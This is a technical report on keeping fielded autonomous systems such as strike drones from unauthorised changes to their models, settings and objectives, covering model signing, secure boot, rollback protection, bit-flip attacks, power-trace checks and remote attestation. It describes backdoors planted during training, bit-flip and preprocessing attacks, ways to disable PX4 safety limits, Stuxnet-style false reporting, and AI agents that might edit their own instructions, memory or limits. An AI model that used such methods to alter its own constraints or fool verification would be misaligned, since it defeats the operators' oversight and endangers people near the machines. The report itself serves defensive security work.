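# Protecting fielded autonomous systems from modification of their objectives and models

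## What would have to stay unchanged, and who might change it

Protecting a fielded autonomous system from modification means making sure the machine in use is still the one somebody tested and approved. The machine may be a drone, an uncrewed vehicle or the controller of a power station. It runs an AI model and acts on the model's output with little or no human help, often where its owner cannot watch it and sometimes where an enemy can reach it. Most of the protection methods come from older fields, such as cryptography and the handling of nuclear weapons. Each protects only some parts of the system and assumes a particular kind of opponent, so the parts and the opponents need to be identified first.

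### Where a drone's behaviour comes from

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a kit that the company ZIR System makes for strike drones. Its hardware is a module about the size of a bar of soap, with a small computer and a camera. It runs a model that the company trained beforehand to recognise infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, flies the drone, and operators upload a mission that sends it to search a set zone for targets. Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as an "autonomous weapon system" if, after somebody switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more human involvement. Drones like this often don't meet that definition. In *Smart weapons*,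 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use and that a human operator makes the final decision on a target.

Much of what the drone does depends on the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the network turns a camera image into a label such as "truck". The distinction between a minivan and an armoured vehicle is spread across the whole set of weights, so an engineer cannot open the file and find a single line that encodes it.

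Ordinary software resizes and adjusts each image before it reaches the model, then applies rules to the model's output, such as how confident the network must be before the drone locks on. Altering this code can affect the drone's behavior as much as altering the weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on AI that runs on phones and similar devices, reports an attack on the image-preparation stage that succeeded against 81.56% of 320 mobile apps and needed no knowledge of the models inside them.

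A drone's behavior also depends on what its operators load before a flight. Ukrainian drones that fly without satellite navigation find their position by comparing the ground below with an uploaded map, so a drone with intact weights and the wrong map goes to the wrong place. Newer systems take instructions in ordinary language. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes Fury, a Scout AI system whose model receives video of the surroundings and a text instruction and directly outputs the robot's actions. TechSpot reported a demonstration in which an off-road vehicle drove to a waypoint, released drones and directed them at an unarmed test truck, while AI agents issued their own sub-commands to the machines. Such agents can also keep a memory between tasks, perhaps notes or a record of earlier results, which becomes another input to their next decision.

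Safety limits are usually stored in yet another place. In PX4, another open-source autopilot, the boundary a drone may not cross and its maximum altitude are settings stored separately from any AI model. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the possible responses to a breach of the boundary, which range from landing or returning home to "None". Setting the maximum radius to zero turns that limit off. If somebody changes these settings after a mission is on board, the autopilot does not immediately recheck the mission against them, even in flight. Limits stored outside the model are still data that somebody could change, so they need protection too.

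The drone's objective is spread across several of these items, so an engineer cannot secure it by locking just one. For the ZIR drone, the weights determine what counts as a tank, the mission data contains the instruction to look for tanks in a particular zone, and what the drone finally does depends on what drives past. These parts are even harder to separate in Fury, because the same one-sentence instruction leads to different actions in different scenes. Locking the text of the instruction is easy and worth doing, but it does not lock how the system interprets that text.

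The vehicle's identity doesn't settle what must stay unchanged either, because the same aircraft can run different decision software. In a test flight, the YFQ-44A, a combat drone that Anduril is building for the US Air Force, switched in mid-air from Shield AI's decision software to Anduril's own, according to the company's release in ASDNews, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) describes separating mission software from the airframe as a way to field the best algorithms quickly, whoever wrote them. Ukrainian developers often retrain their recognition models because the other side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. When a new type of drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a network of acoustic sensors, needs about a week to collect enough recordings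 for training and then updates the stations remotely. A system that nobody could alter would be out of date within months, perhaps weeks. "Unchanged" therefore has to mean unchanged without approval, and every protection has to allow some changes.

### Altered is a different problem from stolen

Security engineers call this property integrity and distinguish it from confidentiality, or secrecy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines it for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, lists what integrity has to cover: the inputs, the preprocessing, the model's parameters, the computation and the outputs.

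A thief who copies a drone's weights leaves the drone working as before. The harm comes later, when the thief builds a copy or studies the model for blind spots. Altering the weights harms the drone itself, though the attacker may learn no secrets. The owner can undo the alteration by reloading the original weights, but has no way to recall a stolen copy. Even when a model's weights are public and there is no secrecy to protect, its users still need to know that their copy is the right one.

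Encryption, the usual defense against theft, does not necessarily prevent tampering. *Tessera* (2026), a design for feeding encrypted weights to an AI chip, keeps the weights secret, but somebody with write access to the memory could corrupt them undetected, which the paper calls a "security-critical gap". The protections that CSIS found on Ukrainian drones also focus on copying and unauthorized use. Developers encrypt the onboard software because an enemy can replicate the hardware within weeks, and one widely used targeting system, the VGI-9, needs a PIN before each mission so that a captor cannot use it. Both measures are sensible, but neither lets the owner check whether a given drone still runs the approved model.

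Much of the published work on securing weights also concentrates on theft. The main framework, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) from the research organisation RAND, focuses "exclusively" on theft, copying or mimicry and leaves integrity, though important, outside its scope. It covers theft thoroughly, with 38 distinct attack vectors and five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. But RAND had in mind models that take up terabytes and serve users online from a data centre, where their size makes copying easier to notice. A recognition model on a computer the size of a bar of soap is small, often offline, and may be captured by the enemy. A follow-up from RAND (2026) extends the framework to algorithms.

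RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, warns that weights can be "stolen or altered", but all six of its controls for weights at the deployment stage list model theft among the threats they address, and none lists tampering. Some of them would still help against alteration by reducing the number of people who can access the weights. One advises keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, which would not work for a drone that must recognise a target while its radio is jammed.

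### Who could make the change, and when

During training, the supplier and everyone who contributes data have the most opportunity to change the model. That group is large in Ukraine, where more than 100 companies train models through one of the defence ministry's platforms and another platform is built on 5 million annotated frames from the battlefield. ZIR's model learned from open-source data. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One of their examples of subversion is a drone with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The drone works normally in tests but fails to engage targets that carry a certain visual marker. They consider states the most likely attackers and rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely.

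The people who could change a model during approval are mostly insiders. Testers examine a file, an official accepts it and someone signs it. Anyone able to swap the file between those steps can put an untested model into service with valid papers. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. The approved file is then loaded onto every device in the fleet through servers, depots and technicians' laptops, and someone could substitute a different file at any of them.

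Once a system is in operation, the enemy is the most obvious party who might change it. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, sort attackers on deployed AI by their access. Some can only choose the sensor inputs and observe the response. Others control software on the device, have physical possession of it, or have it in a laboratory where they can open up its chips. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor designed to detect attacks that change a weight in memory while the system runs. The altered value stays in use until something restores it or reloads the model, and the stored file can remain correct throughout.

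Some systems could also modify themselves. A recognition network like ZIR's cannot rewrite anything, but an AI agent that can issue commands and edit files may be able to change its own instructions, memory or limits. Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of threat actor, one of which is misaligned AI agents, meaning systems that have developed goals their developers did not intend.

Updates give the supplier another opportunity to change the system. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that a supplier can build its own use restrictions into a model, and that even a beneficial update may change which errors the model makes or which requests it will process. The owner, in turn, can remove a constraint on which the original approval depended. Both have the authority to make changes, so a protection that works by checking for authority may not stop them.

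An enemy who captures a device has time alone with the hardware. Oesch and colleagues stress that what an attacker learns from one device is likely to work against others running the same or a similar model. If a captured drone comes back, nobody can be sure what was done to it. Repair carries a milder form of the same risk, because a contractor has permission to open the case and connect tools that may be able to rewrite what is stored inside.

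### Hashes, signatures, keys and roots of trust

Nearly all the technical protections rest on a few cryptographic ideas. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of them. Two different files could share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to produce such a pair, and finding a file that matches a given file's hash by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts. Comparing two hashes is therefore as good as comparing two files. Because a hash depends only on the bits in the file, it works on a model's weights even though no one can say what the individual weights mean, but a matching hash is no evidence that the model is good.

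A hash needs something trustworthy to compare it with, because an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the reference hash beside it. Digital signatures deal with this by means of two mathematically linked keys. The signing authority, whoever approves software and models for the system, keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Each device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures and cannot make them:

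signature = Sign(private key, Hash(file))

Verify(public key, Hash(file), signature) = valid or invalid

An enemy who captures a drone and reads out its public key gains nothing, but one who obtains the private key can approve anything for every drone that trusts it. Oesch and colleagues therefore treat theft of signing keys as a separate scenario and advise that no device in the field should be able to sign releases for the fleet.

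An attacker might also alter whatever on the device runs the check, and a second program added to check the first could be altered in the same way. The series of checks ends at a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or fixed code that every later check relies on. Typically this is start-up code that the manufacturer has made unchangeable, together with a public key, or the hash of one, set permanently in the chip. In secure boot, that code checks the signature of the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the software that loads the model. *Tessera* proposes closing its own gap in a related way, with a tree of hashes over the weights. Each hash is computed from those below it, and protected hardware holds the single hash at the top. Nothing checks the root itself, so a flaw there undermines every later check and can be very hard to repair.

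A valid signature is evidence that the holder of a certain key approved these exact bits. The bits may still be an old version with known faults, or differ from those now running in memory. The approval may also have been a mistake. As Oesch and colleagues write, "An approved artifact may itself be malicious."

### What a guarantee has to state

A buyer learns almost nothing from the term "tamper-proof" alone. A usable guarantee is narrower and can be tested. It specifies what is unchanged, since when, against whom, and on what assumptions. For the ZIR drone, it might say that the model file is bit for bit the one the signing authority approved in March, and that the device last checked it at start-up this morning. It might add that the check holds against an opponent who controls the drone's other software but has not opened the case. The whole guarantee would assume that the start-up code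 is sound and the private key has not leaked.

Researchers often write their claims this way. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a scheme that lets another party verify a neural network's results from a small, cheap device. The scheme assumes that secure boot has worked and excludes physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a sensor inside a locked building, but it leaves out the case that matters most to the owner of a drone that lands in enemy-held territory. Oesch and colleagues would also have the claim state the attacker's budget, including time, equipment and the number of captured devices.

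It is easy to define what must stay unchanged too narrowly. Oesch and colleagues go well beyond the weights, recommending an approved manifest for each device that lists the model, the preprocessing, the software that runs the model, the configuration of the AI chip and the permitted versions. The list does not include the search zone, the map or the boundary settings. Operators may need to change these before every flight, so a hash taken once at the factory could not cover them.

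## Signing a model and checking it on the device

A developer hands over a model as a folder of files. Someone signs the files, a technician copies them onto the drone, the drone starts up, and a program loads the weights into memory. Each step can include a check, and a gap at any step can make the other checks ineffective.

A model with eight billion weights is small for a language model but very large for a drone. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, it fills a 16 GB file. If one of the file's 128 billion bits flips, its new SHA-256 hash will differ from the old one in about 128 of its 256 bits. A device that compares the two hashes can detect the change, but it can't tell from them where the change is or whether it matters.

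### What the signature covers

Weights rarely travel alone. A configuration file describes the network's layout, and a language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the network reads. Someone who swaps either of these can change what the model does without touching a single weight. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format that puts all these files under one signature. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signing program hashes every file, collects the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the list:

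manifest = [Hash(weights), Hash(configuration), Hash(tokenizer), …]

signature = Sign(private key, Hash(manifest))

To verify the model, a device checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes each file's hash, and compares it with the hash listed there. Signing the manifest also prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could pair the weights from the March release with the configuration from the January one, and both signatures would pass.

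The manifest protects only the files the signer listed in it. Under IBM's instructions for checking its Granite language models, the verification tool skips two bookkeeping items left over from the download. That is harmless on a developer's laptop, but a drone's loader shouldn't allow such exceptions, because a program might later read a skipped file.

IBM's instructions also identify the expected signer by an IBM e-mail address. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a bad model, so a valid signature means little unless the device also checks that it came from the expected signer. The OpenSSF format lets an organisation use its own certificates, a bare pair of keys, or Sigstore, an open-source system that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a log. A military signing authority would probably prefer its own keys or a private copy of Sigstore, both of which the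 format allows, to avoid creating a public log entry every time it signs a retrained target recogniser.

Some large suppliers already sign their models this way. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac and colleagues call the format "ready for adoption today", but in May 2026 the latest version of the package that implements it, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha".

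### From power-on to a loaded model

Secure boot protects the program that loads the model. Starting from fixed code in the chip, it checks the firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware), then the operating system, and then the loader. The loader checks the manifest's signature and the model's version number. It then reads the 16 GB of weights, hashes them, compares the result with the manifest, and only then lets the model run.

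The main US guidance on protecting firmware is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by NIST, the national standards institute, as Special Publication 800-193. Its three aims are to protect a machine's firmware against unauthorised changes, to detect any that happen, and to recover from them. NIST released the final version in May 2018, and its *News & Updates* page lists no revision among announcements from late June to October 2026.

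The 2017 public draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* covers the hardware and firmware that prepare a machine to load an operating system. It does not cover the operating system or anything above it, including any AI model, though it encourages manufacturers to extend the series of checks to those layers. A drone's computer could therefore meet every guideline in the draft and still load model weights from storage without checking them.

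The firmware rules should be applied to the model anyway. The draft requires a device to lock the storage that holds its firmware, so that only a signed update can change it. The device must check the signature before the update takes effect, perhaps by writing the new version to a spare region of storage, checking it there, and then switching over. The components that verify updates must survive a power cut partway through. Interrupted transfers are routine for a fleet that gets new weights every week or so, and a drone can still fly after one if it keeps the old model until the new one has passed its check.

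According to the draft, a single computer may also have tens or even hundreds of small controllers with programmable firmware, in the storage drive, network card, power supply and graphics chip. Signing a model's weights gives little assurance if someone has altered the firmware of the chip that computes with them.

Two of the draft's provisions are poorly suited to equipment that an enemy may capture. The first lets the store of public keys be either updatable or permanent. If the owner can update it, the fleet can recover after a thief steals a signing key, but the store is easier to tamper with. A permanent store avoids that problem, but the device will always accept updates signed with the stolen key. The second provision lets a device accept an unsigned update if a physically present user authorises it, for instance by pressing a button or setting a jumper on the board. This helps a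 technician repair a broken machine in a locked server room. NIST warns that the method may not suit places without strong physical security, and equipment behind enemy lines has no such protection.

Settings are harder to protect than code because other software may legitimately change them. The draft calls settings that affect security "critical data". It says changes to them should go through a controlled interface, with an administrator's authorisation and a test that the new value is well formed. It acknowledges that an attacker could use the interface to set a value that is well formed but wrong. In PX4, for example, a maximum radius of zero would pass the test and switch that limit off.

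Somebody also has to decide what happens when a check fails. The draft lets a device alert an administrator, refuse to start, or restore a backup copy, with or without human involvement. Automatic repair is fast, which matters if an attack hits a whole fleet at once, but it may overwrite the evidence of what happened. Refusing to start is the obvious choice for a strike drone on the ground, but stopping a power station's controller may be dangerous, so its operator might prefer to fall back on a simpler control program without the AI model.

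Checking a large model also takes time. If storage delivers 2 GB a second, reading the 16 GB file takes 8 seconds, which is tolerable once, at start-up. Repeating the check every minute would keep the storage busy 13% of the time, and repeating it every ten seconds would keep it busy 80% of the time. Hashing can take even longer than reading. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that took up 8.6 GB on the system tested, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary CPU, depending on the hash function. At that speed, hashing the 16 GB file would take about 48 seconds.

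RAND's catalogue of controls advises operators to verify weights "regularly" using hashes, checksums and signatures, but does not give an interval. The interval hardly matters for a small recognition model, because its weights can be read so quickly. ResNet152, one of the image networks that Gan and Ghodsi tested, occupies 270 MB, which could be read from storage at 2 GB a second in about a seventh of a second.

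### Old versions that still carry a valid signature

A model's signature remains valid after a newer version replaces it. Suppose the developers discover in April that the March model mistakes a certain type of ambulance for an armoured vehicle, and they sign a corrected version. An attacker who can load files onto the drone can then reinstall the March model without a signing key or new malware. The March model will pass the signature check, and the drone will again mistake those ambulances for armoured vehicles.

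The remedy is a version number inside the signed material and a minimum version stored somewhere on the device where the value can go up but not down. The device then applies two tests:

accept the model if Verify(public key, Hash(manifest), signature) = valid and version ≥ minimum

Once the April model has loaded and run successfully, the device raises its minimum version number to April's and refuses the March model from then on. NIST's draft requires firmware update mechanisms to be able to block an unauthorised return to an earlier authentic version that has a security weakness. Arm, whose processor designs are used in most phones and many drones, added a rule on the same problem to its *Base Boot Security Requirements* (2025).

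When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the OpenSSF model-signing format, they listed the model version among the information they still hoped to add. A developer can instead write the version in a configuration file, which the manifest covers like any other file. But the loader must be programmed to check that file, and the system builder must provide a protected record of the minimum acceptable version.

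MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues threats to embedded devices, warns that refusing old versions carries a risk. An attacker who can falsely raise the stored minimum version could make the device inoperable, because it would then reject every genuine version as too old. MITRE advises designers to consider whether the protection suits their product. It probably suits a drone, provided that only verified software can raise the minimum.

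Operators will sometimes want to return to an older model. A model retrained in haste on last week's decoys may be worse than its predecessor at everything else. The signing authority can sign the old weights again under a higher version number, so that going back requires a deliberate decision by someone with a signing key. This works only if the unit can reach the signing authority in time. NIST's draft also describes a case in which the recovery policy specifies a vulnerable version. The device then repairs itself by installing the version the attacker has just defeated, which leaves it open to the same attack.

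### Between the check and the use

Large networks usually run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), which has its own memory. Typically, the CPU reads the model from storage, hashes it, confirms that the hash matches, and sends the weights to the GPU. The check covers only the copy that the CPU read, so it doesn't detect changes made between the check and the GPU's use of the weights. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. A program can create the same problem without a GPU if it hashes a file and then opens it again to load it.

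The simplest way to narrow the gap is to hash the copy that will run, after it has arrived. Two papers from October 2025 propose doing this on the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes an Intel Labs design in which the same chip hashes the weights and runs the model. *Sentry* does the hashing on NVIDIA GPUs and includes detailed measurements.

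A GPU is fast because it does thousands of small jobs at once, and ordinary hashing doesn't divide into small jobs. SHA-256 works through a file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into the result so far:

h(i) = f(h(i − 1), block(i))

The 16 GB file contains 250 million such blocks, which must be processed one after another. Sentry therefore uses a tree of hashes, the structure that *Tessera* proposes for encrypted weights. It cuts the model into pieces of 8,192 bytes, which would make 1,953,125 pieces for the example model. The GPU hashes the pieces independently, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, which would take 21 rounds. This final hash differs from the file's plain SHA-256 hash, so the signing authority must use the tree as well.

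Gan and Ghodsi measured the biggest gain on GPT2-XL, where their GPU computed the SHA-3 hash function 269 times as fast as the CPU. That would cut a 26-second hash to about a tenth of a second. SHA-256 gained much less because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Its speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on their main test card and reached at most 52 times on any card. The version of the method that used the least memory needed only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL, and checking this way doesn't require moving the weights across the machine a second time.

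The time saved is in hashing, so the first load of the 16 GB model would still take 8 seconds from the same storage. Rechecks benefit more, because the weights are already in GPU memory and don't have to be read from storage again. The card in Gan and Ghodsi's main tests can read its memory at 768 GB a second, so it could read 16 GB in about a fiftieth of a second, plus whatever time the hashing adds. At that speed, rechecking between missions, or even during one, begins to look practical. The cards they tested were for workstations and data centres, though, and a drone's small computer would be slower.

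Spoczynski and Melara consider even larger models, and estimate that the check on a 100 GB model would shrink from minutes to seconds. Their figures for the CPU are not entirely consistent. They say SHA-256 takes "several minutes" on a 100 GB model, but their estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB works out at about one minute per 100 GB. They also aim for less than a millisecond per gigabyte on the GPU. This target can only apply to weights already on the GPU, because by their own figure the connection to it carries 32 GB a second, or about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte.

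The protection either scheme provides depends on its assumptions. Gan and Ghodsi consider an attacker who alters the model at any point before it reaches GPU memory, whether on a public model site, in transit or in the user's storage. They assume that the user's machine runs the check honestly and that the system of keys is sound. Their scheme therefore covers a corrupted download or a swapped memory card, but not malware on the drone that skips the check or changes made in GPU memory after the check has passed.

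The Intel design is more ambitious and relies on hardware. It assumes that the operating system, the storage and the connections inside the computer are potentially hostile. It trusts the GPU, the hash functions, the certificate authorities and Intel TDX, a trusted execution environment (a part of the processor that isolates its contents from the rest of the machine). It also trusts TDX Connect, an extension that is supposed to bring the GPU inside the same protected boundary. The design's table of capabilities lists fast hashing as available now, but "tamper-proof verification" and hardware-signed evidence of the result as waiting for that extension.

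The paper's sample code reintroduces the gap. Its model loader reads the file once to compute the hash, then reads it again from the same place into the CPU's memory to load the model. Anyone able to change the file between the two reads could defeat the check. A finished product would presumably read the file only once, but a buyer should ask whether it does.

Both designs still leave time between checks. An example command in the Intel paper repeats the verification every 30 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 600 metres in that time.

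### Weights that change after a correct load

Bits in a computer's memory can change after a model is loaded, and a check at load can't detect this. Cosmic rays and other radiation occasionally flip bits, as do ageing or overheated chips. On some hardware, an attacker can also induce these errors.

Most flipped bits in a model's weights have little effect. In a common 16-bit number format, one flip can change a weight from 0.5 to 0.5005, a difference too small to notice in the output. Flipping a different bit in the same weight changes it from 0.5 to 32,768, which can distort everything the network computes after it.

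*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared deliberate and random bit flips in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that chose the right label out of 1,000 for 69.8% of test pictures. Flipping 13 deliberately chosen bits, out of 93 million, reduced its accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Radiation, which flips bits at random, is therefore mainly a reliability problem, at least for a network of this kind, whereas a capable attacker needs to flip very few bits to make the network useless.

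Those results came from altering the weights in software. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar induced errors in the memory of a real graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, the same type of card Gan and Ghodsi used for their main speed tests. Flipping a single bit cut an image-recognition network's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker had to run a program on the same card as the victim. This is a realistic worry in a shared data centre, but less so on a drone that runs only its owner's software, unless some of that software is already hostile.

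An operator whose drone is only 0.1% accurate will notice that it labels everything at random and ground it, though perhaps not before something has gone wrong. A change that spoils only one category is more worrying, because an ordinary accuracy test could miss it.

Error-correcting memory is the standard defence. It stores a few extra check bits with each group of data bits, and the hardware uses them to repair a single wrong bit and, in the usual design, to detect two. It would have corrected the errors in the *GPUHammer* study. On the A6000, the owner has to switch it on, and it slows models by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory. Most operators of dangerous machinery should accept those losses. However, error-correcting memory does not detect malware that overwrites a weight in the normal way, because the memory computes new check bits whenever a program writes data, so the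 altered weight has correct ones.

Checksums can catch some of these writes. A checksum is simpler and much shorter than a hash, and quick enough to recompute while the network runs. *RADAR* (2021), by Li, Rakin and colleagues, divides the weights into groups and keeps a two-bit checksum for each group in a secure place. On ResNet-18 it detected on average 9.6 of 10 maliciously flipped bits. It then set every weight in an affected group to zero, which brought accuracy back from below 1% to above 69%. In simulation it added less than 1% to the running time. Because each checksum has only two bits, however, many different changes to a group will leave it the same. The method therefore works better against small faults and known patterns of attack than against an opponent who can design changes to evade it. A full hash at load is meant to guard against such an opponent.

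*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) checks a model by measuring the processor's power consumption, without reading the weights. Power consumption varies slightly with the numbers the processor handles, so an altered network leaves a slightly different electrical trace from the original when processing the same input. The method is therefore useful to a customer who bought a model as a sealed product and can't inspect it. *TERMon*'s hardware monitor, by contrast, has to be designed into the machine.

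Before the device goes into service, the owner runs the model on one fixed test input 500 times and records the power use each time. One recording becomes the reference, and software scores how closely each of the other 499 resembles it. In the field, the device runs the same input a few more times, and those recordings are scored against the same reference. A Mann-Whitney U test then calculates how likely it is that the new scores would rank so high or low among the original 499 by chance. The chance of five new scores all falling below the original 499 is about 4 in a trillion. Michscan raises an alarm when the calculated probability is below 1 in 100,000.

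Paul and Zuzak tried this on four small networks running on one type of microcontroller. They made altered versions of each with a hidden backdoor, with harmful retraining or with a few flipped bits. The results depended heavily on the number of new recordings:

| Recordings per check | Altered models detected | Unaltered models passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% to 84%, depending on network and alteration | 23% to 74%, depending on network |
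| 5 | All 1,200 | All 400 |
| 10 | All 1,200 | All 400 |

With three recordings, the method is too unreliable to use because it often flags unmodified models and misses most of the flipped bits. With five, it made no mistakes. In a separate trial on one of the networks, it also caught all 100 versions that differed from the original by a single bit.

These results are impressive, but they come from a laboratory bench. No false alarms in 400 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, a device that ran the check every minute could raise ten false alarms a day, and its operators would soon ignore them. The Michscan paper acknowledges that a failing component or a change in the surroundings can also shift the power readings, and that Michscan can't tell these causes from an attack. A drone's surroundings change on every flight, for example when it leaves a warm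 hangar for freezing air.

The method also needs new reference recordings for each device, and again after every change to the model. A fleet of a thousand drones with weekly updates would need half a million recordings a week. The method also assumes that the device does one job at a time. That assumption fits a small sensor, such as one that listens for a particular sound, better than a drone's computer that handles video, navigation and recognition together.

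A cruder option for small models is to periodically reload the weights into memory from the signed file, with a full check each time. This removes any flipped bits without having to find them. A 270 MB network could be reloaded between flights, or even in the air if a second copy took over briefly. A 16 GB model would be unavailable for at least 8 seconds, or would need twice the memory.

### What a passed check proves

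If the root of trust, the later start-up checks and the keys are sound, the drone's loader accepting a model means that the files on the manifest matched the approved ones bit for bit and that the version was no older than the stored minimum. This applies to the copy the drone runs if the GPU does the hashing, and otherwise to a copy that existed shortly before.

If a drone checks its model at six o'clock, how long the result stays true depends on the memory holding the model and on how often the drone repeats the check. The drone also produces the result itself, so a commander a hundred kilometres away needs some reason to believe its report. And if somebody planted a backdoor during training, or misused the signing key to approve a bad file, the file will pass the check on every drone in the fleet, and the drones will run it.

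## Remote attestation, or how a device proves what it is running

A drone's report that it is running the approved model is unreliable if somebody has altered the software that writes the report. The best-known example of such false reporting is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers found in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed, while showing the operators recorded normal readings. A hash of the controllers' code would have exposed the change, but only if a component that Stuxnet couldn't alter had computed it.

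Remote attestation depends on a small protected part of the device, which measures the rest and signs the result for a distant party to check. Secure boot is a local check on whether a program may start, while attestation lets the distant party find out which programs did start and decide what to do about it.

### One exchange, from challenge to decision

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a common vocabulary for these exchanges. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, but has only "informational" status. It describes roles and messages but does not specify a protocol that two machines could run.

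In remote attestation, the device is called the attester, and it sends evidence about what it is running. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. For a drone unit, the verifier might be a server at headquarters, and the relying party might be the mission-planning system, which loads a target list only onto drones that pass.

The verifier first sends a nonce, a long random number it has never used before, which the drone must include in what it signs. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a drone's evidence and replay it after altering the drone, much as Stuxnet replayed recorded readings.

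The next step is measurement, which for software usually means computing a hash. The code that computes the hash has to be isolated from the code it measures, or altered software could supply the approved hash. Measurement can follow the same sequence as secure boot, with each program hashing the next, down to the model's weights. Each program stores the hash where the program it just measured cannot change it. An altered program could therefore falsify all later measurements, but its own hash would still reveal the alteration.

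The protected component then uses the device's own private key to sign the measurements together with the nonce:

evidence = [nonce, Hash(start-up software), Hash(model), version, …]

The signature stops anyone from altering the evidence in transit or producing it on another machine, as long as the private key never leaves the protected component. The verifier also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to such a component, which the chip's manufacturer can provide with a certificate. But the certificate may show only that the evidence came from a genuine chip of a certain make, and an enemy can buy the same chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A military verifier should likewise keep a list of individual drones' keys and remove the key of any drone that goes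 missing.

Even that may not establish which machine is at the other end. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a client could verify a legitimate server and still end up encrypting its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. For a drone unit, the equivalent would be an unaltered drone answering the challenge while an altered one receives the mission.

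A genuine, freshly signed report may still describe a drone running malware, so the verifier compares each measurement with a list of reference values, normally the hashes of the approved software. An attacker who can edit this list can get anything approved. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date. If the developers retrain a recognition model every week, a verifier with last week's list will reject every updated drone. A verifier that keeps old entries for too long will accept a drone that someone has rolled back to a faulty version.

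Finally, the relying party decides whether to trust the device by applying its own rules to the verifier's result. By default, it treats a device as unfit until a good result arrives. A result that is sufficient for a reconnaissance flight might not be sufficient for an armed one. Birkholz and colleagues also describe using attestation in power grids and chemical plants, where dangerous equipment would accept commands only from controllers that had passed it.

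The nonce proves less about time than it seems to. It shows that the drone signed the evidence after the challenge arrived, but the measurements inside may be much older. The verifier can put an upper limit on their age:

age of measurement ≤ (time since the verifier sent the nonce) + (delay between measuring and signing)

Suppose the drone hashed its model at 6:00 and answered a challenge at 8:15. The answer may arrive within two seconds, but the measurement is two and a quarter hours old. The verifier can time the response with its own clock, but it has to rely on the drone for the measurement's age. Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no clock of their own and would have to read one that the rest of the device controls.

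### The component that does the measuring

*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) divides attestation schemes by how much special hardware they need. Some old equipment has none, so it has nowhere to hide a key from malware. The verifier can judge such a device's answer only by its speed, assuming that an altered device needs extra time to fake a good one. This method is unreliable if the connection's delay varies or if a faster computer helps the device produce the fake answer, and both are plausible on a battlefield radio link.

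At the other extreme, dedicated hardware performs the entire attestation. *Sancus*, one such design for small chips, is very fast but adds significant cost, according to the comparison in *CASU* (2022). The same comparison includes SIMPLE, which needs no hardware changes but protects only against remote attackers.

VRASED, the design that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose, takes a middle course. It stores a secret key and a short measuring program in memory that nobody can rewrite, and adds a small circuit to guard them. The program computes its answer from the challenge and the contents of memory:

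answer = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), memory)

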